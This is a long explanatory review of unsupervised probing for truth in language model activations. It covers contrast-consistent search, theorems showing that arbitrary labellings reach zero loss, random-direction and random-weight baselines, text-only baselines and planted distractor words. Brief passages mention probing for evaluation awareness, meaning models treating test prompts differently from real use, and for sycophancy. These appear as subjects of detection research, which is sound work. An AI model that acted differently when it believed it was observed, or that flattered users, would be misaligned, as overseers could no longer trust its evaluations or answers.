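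They attribute the failure to how easily the consistency loss can be satisfied. The loss is near zero whenever a + b is near zero, which happens along any direction where the activations hardly vary, whatever that direction encodes. A space with thousands of dimensions has many such directions. The confidence term requires scores far from zero, and with weights of a fixed length, only high-variance directions can produce them. On film reviews, directions trained on confidence alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the top principal component of the activations. Directions trained on consistency alone had almost no overlap with the leading principal components. CCS directions fell in between, which fits the low similarity that Fry and colleagues found between CCS and PCA directions.

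The confidence term thus biases CCS towards salient features. This bias raises accuracy on these datasets because the researchers wrote pairs whose members differ in little besides the correct answer, which makes that difference one of the largest in the activations. If another property varied more, the same bias would pull the probe towards it instead. Schouten and Bloem argue that a better objective would reward consistency relative to the variance along a direction.

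### When a pair differs in more than one way

To pursue that idea, Schouten and Bloem dropped the confidence part and searched for the direction with the largest consistency part, the mean of −2ab. This search is an eigenproblem, which standard linear algebra can solve without gradual training from a random start. The solution is a full set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, each with a number, called an eigenvalue, that here measures how strongly the members of the pairs oppose each other along that direction. Among the three invented directions above, A would come first with 2, C second with 0 and B last with −2.

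At the answer token, the top eigenvector was as accurate as CCS on datasets where all CCS runs agreed. Where the runs disagreed, its accuracy fell between those of the worst and best runs.

| Dataset | CCS, lowest run (%) | CCS, median (%) | CCS, highest run (%) | Top eigenvector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
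| Cities and countries | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Film reviews | 86 | 87 | 88 | 87 |
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 49 | 86 | 90 | 82 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 51 | 55 | 68 | 53 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 46 | 50 | 61 | 50 |

The eigenvalues help explain why the runs varied so widely on datasets such as SNLI. If the members of each pair differed in just one property, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, and on Amazon reviews it was. On COPA, two stood out, and on SNLI the values declined gradually. In general, the eigenvalues were more evenly spread on the datasets where CCS was less reliable.

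Each question in COPA, where two eigenvalues were large, gives an event and asks which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect. Schouten and Bloem looked at the questions with the most extreme scores on the top eigenvector and found that it separated unpleasant answers from pleasant ones. For "The smoke alarm went off", the high score went to the correct answer, "I burnt my dinner". For a host who serves dinner to guests, it went to the wrong answer, "His guests went hungry". When neither option was especially pleasant or unpleasant, as with a car that either accelerates or has its door open, both scores were close to zero. The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs.

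The sentiment interpretation is based on reading examples, not on a test with sentiment labels, but it fits the scores well. Several large eigenvalues indicate that the pairs differ in several ways, and a researcher can then inspect each direction. But the eigenvalues don't show which direction is truth, and on COPA the larger one corresponded to the wrong property. A single large eigenvalue doesn't establish that its property is truth either, because a dataset could isolate one property that only correlates with the correct answer.

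Two properties can also both be perfectly consistent. Suppose the members of every pair score 1 and −1 for one property and 3 and −3 for another. The eigenproblem selects the second property because its scores are larger, so it still favors salience. Schouten and Bloem's other version divides by the variance along the direction. This removes the preference for salience, but the two properties then get the same value, so consistency provides no basis for choosing between them.

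### Any labelling can reach zero loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this problem is completely general. For example, a coin toss for each of four questions could set h to 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A probe could then give h to the text ending in "Yes" and 1 − h to the text ending in "No".

| Question | Correct answer | Coin | p("Yes" text) | p("No" text) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
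| Are cats mammals? | Yes | heads | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 81? | Yes | tails | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Peru? | No | heads | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Lima in Egypt? | No | tails | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The consistency loss on each question is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The averaged prediction is [h + (1 − (1 − h))]/2 = h, so the probe answers "Yes" exactly when the coin lands heads. It is right on two questions out of four, and no probe can have a lower loss. The proof requires only that h is 0 or 1, so it covers all 16 ways of labelling these questions and every labelling of any larger set, which is their first theorem.

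The result is consistent with direction B, where a property that both members share drops out. Both members share the coin toss h because it is part of the question, but a probe that gave h to both would have a loss of 1 on tails and 2 on heads. The probe in the proof instead detects whether the answer word matches the coin: "Yes" with heads or "No" with tails. Truth has the same form, because whether the correct answer is "Yes" is a fact about the question, and a text is true when its answer word matches that fact. A probe that detects such a match has a low loss, whichever fact about the question the answer word is matched against.

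The second theorem extends the result from the zero-loss case to real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. For any trained probe and any labelling of the questions, there is a new probe that follows the labelling everywhere and has the same loss as the original. The new probe keeps the original outputs wherever the original prediction agrees with the labelling, and replaces each output p with 1 − p wherever it disagrees. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum differs from 1 by 0.1 in both cases, so the consistency loss is 0.01 before and after.

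This works only with a small change to the confidence loss. The original loss rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so the swap would change it from 0.04 to 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version based on the distance to 0 or 1, whichever is closer, and it gives 0.01 before and after the swap. They see no reason for the loss to favour low outputs, and they also use the symmetric version in their experiments.

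A low loss alone is not evidence that a probe has found truth. But the theorems cover all possible probes, including one that looks up each question in a list. Farquhar and colleagues note that the theorems do not prove that a linear probe can express the solutions they describe, or that training would find them.

### When a linear probe can follow a coin toss

Whether a linear probe can express them depends on the number of questions and the number of dimensions. Suppose there are n questions, and let sᵢ be +1 if the coin for question i lands heads and −1 if it lands tails. The probe follows the coins if some direction w satisfies

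w · xᵢ⁺ = sᵢcᵢ and w · xᵢ⁻ = −sᵢcᵢ

for every question, where each cᵢ is a positive number of our choosing. Multiplying w by a large number then pushes all the outputs towards 0 or 1, and the loss towards zero.

These are 2n equations. If the 2n activations were linearly independent, meaning that none was a weighted sum of the others, a suitable w would exist for every set of scores. Subtracting the averages makes the activations within each group, "Yes" and "No", add up to zero, so they are not fully independent. The scores within each group must therefore also add up to zero, and this is the only restriction if there are no other dependencies.

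Subtracting the averages rules out only the probe that always gives the same answer. A linear probe can still fit 14 of the 16 labellings, the exceptions being all heads and all tails. The four scores must add up to zero, so they cannot all have the same sign. Scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1 fit two heads and two tails, and scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3 fit three heads and one tail. Adding a constant offset to the probe doesn't make the two excluded labellings possible. For four heads, the offset would have to be positive to make every "Yes" score positive and negative to make every "No" score negative.

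For most datasets, Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions. One phrasing of the prompt gives two activations per question, or 1,200 in total, of which at most 1,198 can be linearly independent. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so unless there are further dependencies among them, a linear probe can match answers assigned by any 600 coin tosses that include both heads and tails, with a loss arbitrarily close to zero.

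Their main experiments pooled about nine phrasings per dataset, which makes roughly 5,400 pairs and 10,800 activations. That is far more than 4,096, so the guarantee from this count no longer holds. Arbitrary labellings may still be possible, because the nine versions of a question are not unrelated points. If a change of phrasing moved every activation by the same amount, subtracting each phrasing's average would make the nine versions coincide, and the problem would shrink back to 600 questions. Real activations presumably fall somewhere between that case and nine unrelated points. The count does apply directly to experiments with a single phrasing and several hundred questions, provided the model is wide enough.

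Even if a probe that follows a coin toss exists, training may not find it. Activations can be linearly independent and still vary very little along many directions, and the probe would then need very large weights on those directions. Burns and colleagues started each run from weights of length one and trained for 1,000 steps, which favours directions where the activations vary a lot. In a high-dimensional model, many probes come close to the lowest possible loss, and the training procedure determines which of them the researcher gets. Farquhar and colleagues likewise conclude from the theorems that if CCS finds truth, the reason lies in the model, the prompt and the optimizer rather than in the loss itself.

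### What held-out pairs rule out

Defenders of CCS can rightly reply that a probe fitted to 600 coin tosses has learned nothing about the next one. On new questions, its outputs will be confident, but the two outputs for a pair will often not sum to 1. If the outputs for each new pair were 0 or 1 at random, half the pairs would get two equal outputs, and the average loss would be 0.75, compared with 0.20 for a probe that always outputs 0.4. A researcher can detect this failure without labels by computing the loss on new pairs.

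Arbitrary labellings therefore cannot explain why CCS did better than chance on test questions. A probe can stay consistent on new pairs only if it detects something that the model's activations encode about questions in general.

A direction that encodes only the topic of a question gives both members of a pair the same score. To have low consistency loss on new pairs, a topic-based probe needs a direction that encodes whether the answer word matches the topic, such as "Yes" for animals and "No" for companies. A linear probe cannot build this match from separate directions for the topic and the answer word, so the model must already have computed it. Computing whether an answer matches an irrelevant property of the question is less obviously useful to a model than computing whether the answer is correct. This requirement restores part of the original argument for CCS, because it cuts the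 candidates from every possible labelling to a limited set of encoded properties.

Other properties besides truth remain in that set. On COPA, the pleasantness of the answer differs within many pairs, and this generalizes to new pairs. The same holds for whether an answer agrees with a character's opinion, if the model represents that agreement. The theorems do not determine how many such opinions a given model encodes strongly enough for CCS to find, so this has to be tested empirically.

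Further consistency requirements could rule out some of the properties that satisfy the loss. EleutherAI proposes paraphrase invariance, which requires a probe to give roughly the same output for statements with the same meaning. This would exclude properties that depend on wording, but not a speaker's opinions, since a consistent speaker also accepts paraphrases of what they believe. Farquhar and colleagues make this point about added consistency requirements in general.

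They compare their result to a 2019 proof about disentanglement, the attempt to recover the separate factors behind a dataset, such as the shape and colour of objects in images. Locatello and colleagues showed that unlabelled data alone cannot identify those factors. Suppose two independent factors each follow the same bell curve. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud that looks the same when rotated by 45 degrees. The rotated axes mix the two factors but describe the data equally well. A method can still recover the right factors if its assumptions happen to fit the data. For CCS, the main assumption is that truth is among the most salient properties that switch with the answer.

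That assumption holds for some datasets and fails for others. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports CCS's accuracy with the best layer and the better sign for each dataset. CCS reached 67% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca (responses to instructions). A newer unsupervised method, which searches for labels that are mutually coherent according to the model, reached 77%, 91% and 68% on the same datasets. Correct answers on TruthfulQA can therefore be identified without labels much more accurately than CCS identified them.

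Coherence has a similar problem, however. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* tested simpler methods that use some of the same components, and warns that they may fail where some human beliefs are consistent and salient but wrong.

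## How well random directions and untrained networks separate the data

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) compared the accuracy of CCS with a stricter baseline than the 50% expected from a coin toss. He tested random, untrained probe directions on datasets that Burns and colleagues had used. On some of the easier datasets, these probes averaged 75% accuracy.

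Other researchers have randomized the model instead of the probe. If the activations of a network with random weights separate as well as the trained model's, the separation is not evidence of anything the trained model has learned.

### What a random direction can score

Roger used UnifiedQA and GPT-J on datasets where a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate. He followed the CCS procedure but stopped before training the probe. As in the original experiments, he swapped a probe's two answers if its accuracy was below 50%.

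CCS did better than the random probes, though Roger did not think the margin was huge. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors fivefold, from 25% to 5%. He agreed that studies should report this baseline, but doubted that random directions would do so well on most models and datasets, because UnifiedQA was trained to answer questions, which should make correctness especially salient in its activations, and film reviews are among the easiest data.

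Choosing whichever sign scores better explains very little of the 75% accuracy, since it raises pure guessing to only about 52% on 400 test items. The other 23 points come from the activations. A random direction is applied to the same activations as any other probe, so if a statement's truth shifts them far enough, most random directions will partly separate true statements from false ones.

A simple model shows roughly how large the shift has to be. Suppose each contrast difference is +m when the first answer is correct and −m when it is wrong, with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise spread evenly over many dimensions added in both cases. The two cases are equally common, and the threshold is zero. Let r be the squared length of m divided by the noise variance summed over all dimensions.

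In d dimensions, a random direction typically captures about 1/√d of the length of m. It also captures 1/√d of the overall size of the noise, so d cancels out. With the better sign, the accuracy of the direction is Φ(√r · |Z|). Here Z is a standard Gaussian number that depends on the direction drawn, and Φ(x) is the probability that another such number, N, falls below x. If we plot |Z| and N as a point, its angle is equally likely to be anything from −90° to 90°, and N is below √r · |Z| whenever the angle is below arctan(√r). Averaged over all directions, this gives

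average accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(√r)/π

The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the best direction in the same model with 1,024 dimensions, the size of UnifiedQA's activations.

| r | Truth's share of total variance | Average random direction | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 51% | 84% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 53% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 60% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% |

The random-probe baseline therefore measures how salient truth is, not how well the activations encode it. At r = 0.01, random directions barely beat chance even though an almost perfect direction exists. The formula can't convert Roger's 75% into an exact share of variance, because a few directions in real activations usually carry far more variance than the rest, which violates the model's assumptions.

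In this model, when r = 1, the accuracy of a single random direction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%, with an average of 75%. A probe with 95% accuracy makes a fifth as many errors as the average random direction, but one random direction in ten does at least as well. A fair comparison therefore needs the spread of the random scores as well as their average. Roger reports that both CCS and labelled probes scored higher than lucky random draws would explain.

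Much of the 75% may come from the contrast pairs. Suppose that truth shifts each text's activation by a vector of squared length 1, that the question's topic and wording add a variance of 99, and that other noise adds 1. On single texts, r is 1/100, and random directions average 53%. Subtracting one text in each pair from the other cancels everything they share. It also doubles the shift, so its squared length becomes 4, and leaves a noise variance of 2. This raises r to 2, and random directions then average 80%.

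When a study doesn't choose the sign of its random directions, their average AUROC will be near 0.5 however separable the data is, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2 and both directions are equally likely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests random directions on prompts from a test set and from real user conversations. Their AUROC stayed close to 0.5 at every layer in all six models. This narrow spread is evidence against a highly salient difference, which would have produced many scores near 0 and near 1. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* instead gives its random probe whichever sign has the higher AUROC, so salience raises that baseline.

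### Twenty accurate directions, or one

If many random directions are fairly accurate, CCS may have found just one of many good directions. Roger tested this by running CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over twenty rounds, especially in UnifiedQA. For a probe trained on all the datasets, accuracy went from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second.

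He then deleted a different direction, the one from the average activation of false texts to the average activation of true ones. Deleting a direction means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it. After this single deletion, both CCS and labelled probes fell to about 50%.

Twenty perpendicular directions can each separate true from false, yet deleting one direction can destroy the separation. These two results seem to conflict, but an example with four invented points shows how both can happen.

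| Truth value | Activation | Horizontal direction deleted | Difference of averages deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| true | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| false | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| false | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) | (1, −1) |

The horizontal and vertical directions each separate the true points from the false points perfectly, so after the horizontal direction is deleted, the vertical one still separates them. The true points average (2, 2) and the false points average (−2, −2), so the line between the averages is diagonal. Deleting that diagonal direction puts each true point exactly on top of a false one, and no probe can then exceed 50% accuracy.

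In a real model, the shift between the two groups' averages can spread over hundreds of dimensions. A direction whose cosine similarity with the shift is 0.3 may classify very well, but deleting it leaves 95% of the shift's length. Deleting twenty perpendicular directions, each with a similarity of 0.2, would still leave 45%. Deleting the shift itself gives the two groups the same average score along every direction, which removes what a linear probe normally relies on. Roger notes that in some datasets, outliers distort the averages and a probe can still beat chance after this deletion.

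Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that it might be hard to find the one that corresponds to the model's beliefs. Combinations of good probes are often good probes too, so he estimated that picking out the right one would take at least twenty bits of information, one for each direction. Burns, who had expected a handful of candidates, replied that the twenty directions may all sort the texts into the same two groups, in which case they need not be different features. Many different planes can fit between two well-separated groups in a high-dimensional space. The result of deleting the difference of averages made Burns think there was functionally only one truth-like direction. He suggested looking for it without labels by taking the difference between the averages of the two groups that CCS finds.

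The probes' accuracies show that they classify these datasets similarly. Two probes that are 92% and 91% accurate are wrong on 8% and 9% of questions, so they can disagree on at most 17%. This supports Burns's reply, but only for questions that nearly all the probes get right. Two directions could agree on film reviews and still disagree on common misconceptions, where what people say differs from what is true. The number of perpendicular directions and their accuracy on easy data don't show whether they would disagree there.

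Roger's experiment also gives a reason not to test whether a model uses a property by deleting a probe's direction, since the property may remain readable elsewhere. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives an even simpler example, in which an activation holds the same value twice and the probe reads only one copy. He trained small networks on tasks such as tracking the nesting depth of brackets, deleted the probe's direction, and fitted a new probe to what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original.

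### The loss on new pairs

A probe that fits random labels on its training questions would be inconsistent on new ones, so its loss on new pairs would be high. Roger measured this loss for ordinary CCS probes, and on some datasets it was higher than 0.20, the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. The probes often gave both members of a new pair a high probability, or both a low one.

The probes' accuracy stayed high despite their high losses. If a probe gives 0.99 to the correct member of a pair and 0.90 to the wrong one, the loss is about 1.6, but the averaged prediction is 0.545, which still selects the right answer. Roger attributes the high losses to overfitting and recommends more data or stronger limits on the size of the weights. Burns was less concerned, because he sees CCS as a way of sorting examples into two groups and because a researcher can always include the questions of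 interest in the unlabelled training data.

That reply supports CCS as a classifier, but not the argument that a probe's consistency shows it has found something truth-like, since some accurate probes are inconsistent on questions outside their training data.

### Probes on networks with random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found brain regions that apparently predicted the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that studies of neural networks need a similar check, running the whole analysis on a network with random weights.

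In one of its experiments, the researchers looked for the sentiment of film reviews in BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. For each layer, they averaged the activations over each of 1,000 sentences and fitted a linear probe using sentiment labels. They did the same for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a large effect size, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. A layer would have met the usual 5% threshold only if no more than four of the 100 copies did as well.

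A probe can classify sentiment from an untrained network's activations because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. Each word gets its own arbitrary vector, and the average over a sentence retains a trace of the words in it. A probe trained on labelled reviews can learn that the trace of "awful" goes with negative ones. The probe's success is therefore poor evidence that BERT represents sentiment. The experiment does not establish that BERT fails to represent it, however, and BERT's advantage over the copies with random weights grew in the later layers.

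In another experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from how the 160-million-parameter Pythia model represents their names. The researchers kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and randomized only the layers. The embeddings alone gave an R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts, of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. After the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. The final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so training taught the layers something about location. But comparing the trained layers only with guessing would have overstated how much they learned, because the embeddings already contained some of that information.

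Randomizing all the weights tests whether the information depends on training at all. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the other layers tests what training those layers adds.

In one small test using the stricter version of this control, probes separated true from false statements well only when the network was trained. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) randomizes the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and fits four kinds of labelled probe to statements about which class an animal belongs to. On held-out statements, the probes' AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights, and all four were 1.0 with the trained weights. The result differs from the one for film reviews probably because "awful" suggests a negative review wherever it appears, while "fish" can appear in true and false statements alike, so a trace of the individual words is not enough to judge the statement.

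In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) applied the control to 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions. They represented each concept by 50 hand-picked tokens and kept only the sign of each number in an activation. They scored each dimension by how well its sign separated the concept's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary, and counted a concept as found if at least one dimension scored 0.75 or higher.

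| Model | Score, trained | Score, random weights | Concepts found with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The random-weight scores are well above 0.5, partly because choosing the best of several thousand dimensions raises the score even for a meaningless set of tokens. When Nalagatla and colleagues tested 100 arbitrary sets of 50 tokens in the trained models, the top 5% scored above about 0.63 to 0.65. Only Mistral's random-weight score is higher than that. They attribute the remaining separation to similarities between input embeddings that pass through random layers.

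This is good evidence that the concepts depend on training, though the control used only one random draw of the weights for each model. It is weaker evidence that the layers compute the concepts, because the trained embeddings alone were enough to find between 163 and 175 of them in each model.

The results are less reassuring for methods that choose their own features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions without labels and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers often treat these directions as the model's concepts. To check whether a direction is interpretable, they have a language model explain it from texts where it is active, then test how well the explanation identifies the tokens that activate the direction.

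Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of them. In many settings, automated explanations of the autoencoders' features were about as accurate for the randomized models as for the trained ones, particularly in the larger models. When the researchers replaced the token embeddings in a trained model with random noise that changed each time a token appeared, accuracy fell to near chance. An autoencoder can therefore find interpretable directions in an untrained network, as long as each token keeps the same embedding.

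Directions in the randomized models tended to respond to one token or just a few, regardless of depth. In the trained model, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A direction that responds only to the word "eighty" is easy to explain accurately, so it gets a high score without representing anything abstract. Nalagatla and colleagues chose their concepts in advance, and each covered many different tokens, which may be why random weights did so badly in their test.

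None of these experiments used contrast pairs, so they do not show how CCS would perform on an untrained network. A direct test would run CCS on the same pairs in a network with random weights and compare its accuracy with that of random directions in that network.

### What each baseline rules out

Random directions and random weights replace different parts of an experiment. Researchers can also replace the labels, or replace the activations with the text.

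| Baseline | What it replaces | What a high baseline score means |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | The search for a probe | The property is so salient that finding it takes little searching |
| Random labels | The property | The probe can memorize examples or exploit the structure of the data |
| Random weights | What the model learned in training | The input already carries enough information |
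| Text only | The model's activations | Simple features of the wording predict the labels |

To rule out a rival explanation, a result has to beat the baseline that tests that explanation. For example, the truth of the animal statements can't be read from the activations of a network with random weights, but this doesn't show how salient truth is in the trained model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the best-known form of the random-label baseline in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. In their control task, each word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so "love" might always be tag 17. A probe can then do well on new sentences only if it has memorized the tags of words it saw in training. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. They found that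 linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective.

This design requires repeated words. If each example had its own independent random label, a held-out test would already expose a probe that had memorized the labels. Datasets of facts often repeat their subjects, such as cities. When the same cities appear in the training and test statements, a fair control gives each city a random label and tests whether the probe can learn it.

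Two papers object to the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorization, which makes it a poor match for the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that accuracy on the control task depends only on the probe. It found that this accuracy dropped substantially for a model with random weights, so the activations also affect how easy memorization is.

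Later studies have adapted random labels to test specific rival explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate successful from failed activations taken from a model's written reasoning. Success depends partly on an activation's position in the text, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. The probes scored higher with real labels than with shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their performance.

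### How much the wording gives away

A model computes its activations from the text, so in principle a sufficiently capable reader could recover from the text alone anything a probe finds. A text-only baseline tests only whether the probe finds something that simple features of the wording don't reveal.

Word counts alone would not let CCS separate the data. The two members of a contrast pair differ only in their last word, and subtracting each group's average removes that word's effect.

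Without such pairs, differences in wording can explain much of the separation. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six datasets for detecting hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. In four of them, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A baseline that only measures word overlap between the answers scored AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.98 on these four datasets. On the other two, where models had written their answers freely, it scored about 0.50, and the detectors that work without labels also fell to near chance. Two probes trained with labels reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on one of the freely written datasets, but on the other, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

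Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that a detector that only matches the text baseline is not detecting hallucination. Equal scores alone don't show this, since a probe for an internal state and a word counter could both succeed on the same easy data. The collapse on freely written answers is stronger evidence for their conclusion.

The same ambiguity arises with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97 for a classifier given only the words of a response. These were at most 0.08 below the activation probes' scores, and at most 0.03 below for Gemma-3-12B-IT. The probes' scores on this data are therefore little evidence that they detect anything beyond style.

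One remedy is to build test data in which the wording misleads. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probes Llama 3.1 8B for the kinds of capability a question requires, using 220 questions whose wording suggests the wrong answer. The activation probes were 79% accurate, while three text-only classifiers were about 62% accurate. Negation can have a similar effect in truth datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that a wording classifier trained on plain city statements was only 35% accurate on negated ones, because the cues it had learned reversed. Its accuracy would have been 65% if the choice of which side to label "true" had been made again for the negated statements.

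Another remedy is to test on words that the classifier did not see in training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, compared pairs of sentences that differ in moral character. When the sentences differed by one loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", a classifier using only word counts was 86% accurate, after choosing the sign that gave the higher accuracy. He then wrote pairs whose key words are mild, such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother, and the accuracy from word counts fell to 63%.

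In the main test, probes were trained on three types of sentence and tested on a fourth that shared almost none of the key words. Probes on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 averaged 84.8%, while word counts averaged 59.8%. At the start of the model's training, when its weights were still random, the probes scored about 55%. Neither wording nor random weights therefore explain the 84.8%.

A language model can extract much more information from a text than word counts can. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, to predict each model's eventual answer. They compared the probes with another language model that read the reasoning so far and identified which answer, if any, the text had reached. On questions that mostly test recall, the probes could predict the answer much earlier than the model reading the text. On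 harder science questions, the two improved at more similar rates.

The reader could decline to answer, which discouraged it from solving the questions itself. The probes' early lead therefore shows that the activations contained an answer that was not yet in the written reasoning, but it doesn't rule out that a capable reader could have worked out the same answer from the question.

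## Planted distractions: random words and a character's opinion

The baselines measure how easily true and false answers separate, but not what an unsupervised method does when it could detect another property instead of truth. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues ran two experiments in which they planted a feature in the prompts at random, so that it had no connection with the correct answers, and checked whether the probes detected the feature or the answers.

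Farquhar and colleagues used three models. Chinchilla-70B predicts each token from the tokens before it, as today's chat models do. T5-11B is one of the models Burns and colleagues had tested, and T5-FLAN-XXL is the same model with extra training to follow instructions. They ran CCS, PCA and k-means on each set of contrast pairs, using 50 random seeds per method. For CCS, the seeds differ only in the probe's starting weights. Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss, but Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50, which shows how often CCS learns a different probe.

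### Banana or Shed

The first experiment uses film reviews. Each review appears in a pair of prompts, which continue "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is" and then end with "positive" in one and "negative" in the other. The modified version adds a full stop and the same word to both prompts in a pair. The word is "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest.

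With the ordinary prompt, all three methods classified the reviews well on Chinchilla. With the extra word, their accuracy on sentiment dropped to 50%. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" reviews from "Shed" reviews with high accuracy. The CCS runs fell into two groups, and a substantial number of them separated the two words perfectly. Sentiment was still present in the activations, because in a plot of the top three principal components, the points grouped first by word and then, less distinctly, by sentiment.

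The unsupervised methods did not always find the planted word instead of the correct answer. On DBpedia, where the model chooses between two topics for a short text, Chinchilla's activations varied more with the correct choice than with the word, so PCA and k-means still found the correct answers. CCS found either the answers or the word, depending on the seed. In T5-11B, every unsupervised method was close to chance on this dataset, although a probe trained with labels solved it. Farquhar and colleagues take this to mean that the information was there but not salient enough. That is weak evidence, because they report the labelled probe's accuracy on its training data, and a linear probe with that many dimensions may have memorized the labels.

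### Why a shared word does not cancel

According to a reply under the forum post where Farquhar, Varma and colleagues discussed their results, the probe detects how the word combines with the label, much as the probe in their proof detects whether the answer word matches a coin toss. A reader had objected that this result looked impossible, because both members of a pair end in the same word and a probe that detected only the word would have a high consistency loss.

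Suppose a model encodes three things about the end of each text, each as 1 or −1: which label it contains, which word follows, and the product of the two.

| End of text | Label | Word | Label × word |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Subtracting each label's average sets the first column to zero. The word column remains after that step, but it cancels when one member of a pair is subtracted from the other. The product column remains after both steps. Its contrast difference is 1 − (−1) = 2 for a "Banana" pair and −1 − 1 = −2 for a "Shed" pair. A probe along this direction gives the two members of a pair opposite outputs, so its loss is low, and it classifies every "Banana" review as positive and every "Shed" review as negative.

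The product carries the same information as XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two things holds. Truth in a contrast pair is also a product, of the label and the review's sentiment, so a fix that removed every such product would remove truth too.

A model may encode whether "positive" goes with "Banana" even though it has no obvious reason to compute this. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) cites evidence that models encode the XOR of seemingly arbitrary features. The evidence is from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, tested on statements about cities. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half of each group contained the word "not". A linear probe trained with labels could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present (their XOR), which has no apparent use to the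 model. Subtracting separate averages for statements with and without "not" made "not" unreadable, but the XOR stayed readable. CCS likewise subtracts a separate average for each label.

This ability depends on training. When the model's weights were shuffled, probes could still read "Alice" and "not" separately, but their accuracy on the XOR did not exceed 75%. A probe can reach that accuracy by detecting whether at least one of the two words is present.

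This separation may not require a dedicated feature for the combination of label and word. Suppose that changing "negative" to "positive" shifts the activation by (4, 1) when "Banana" follows and by (4, −1) when "Shed" follows. The average shift is (4, 0). Subtracting the averages removes this shift from every contrast difference, leaving (0, 1) for "Banana" pairs and (0, −1) for "Shed" pairs. The two words therefore become separable whenever the label's effect depends consistently on the word after it, even if only slightly.

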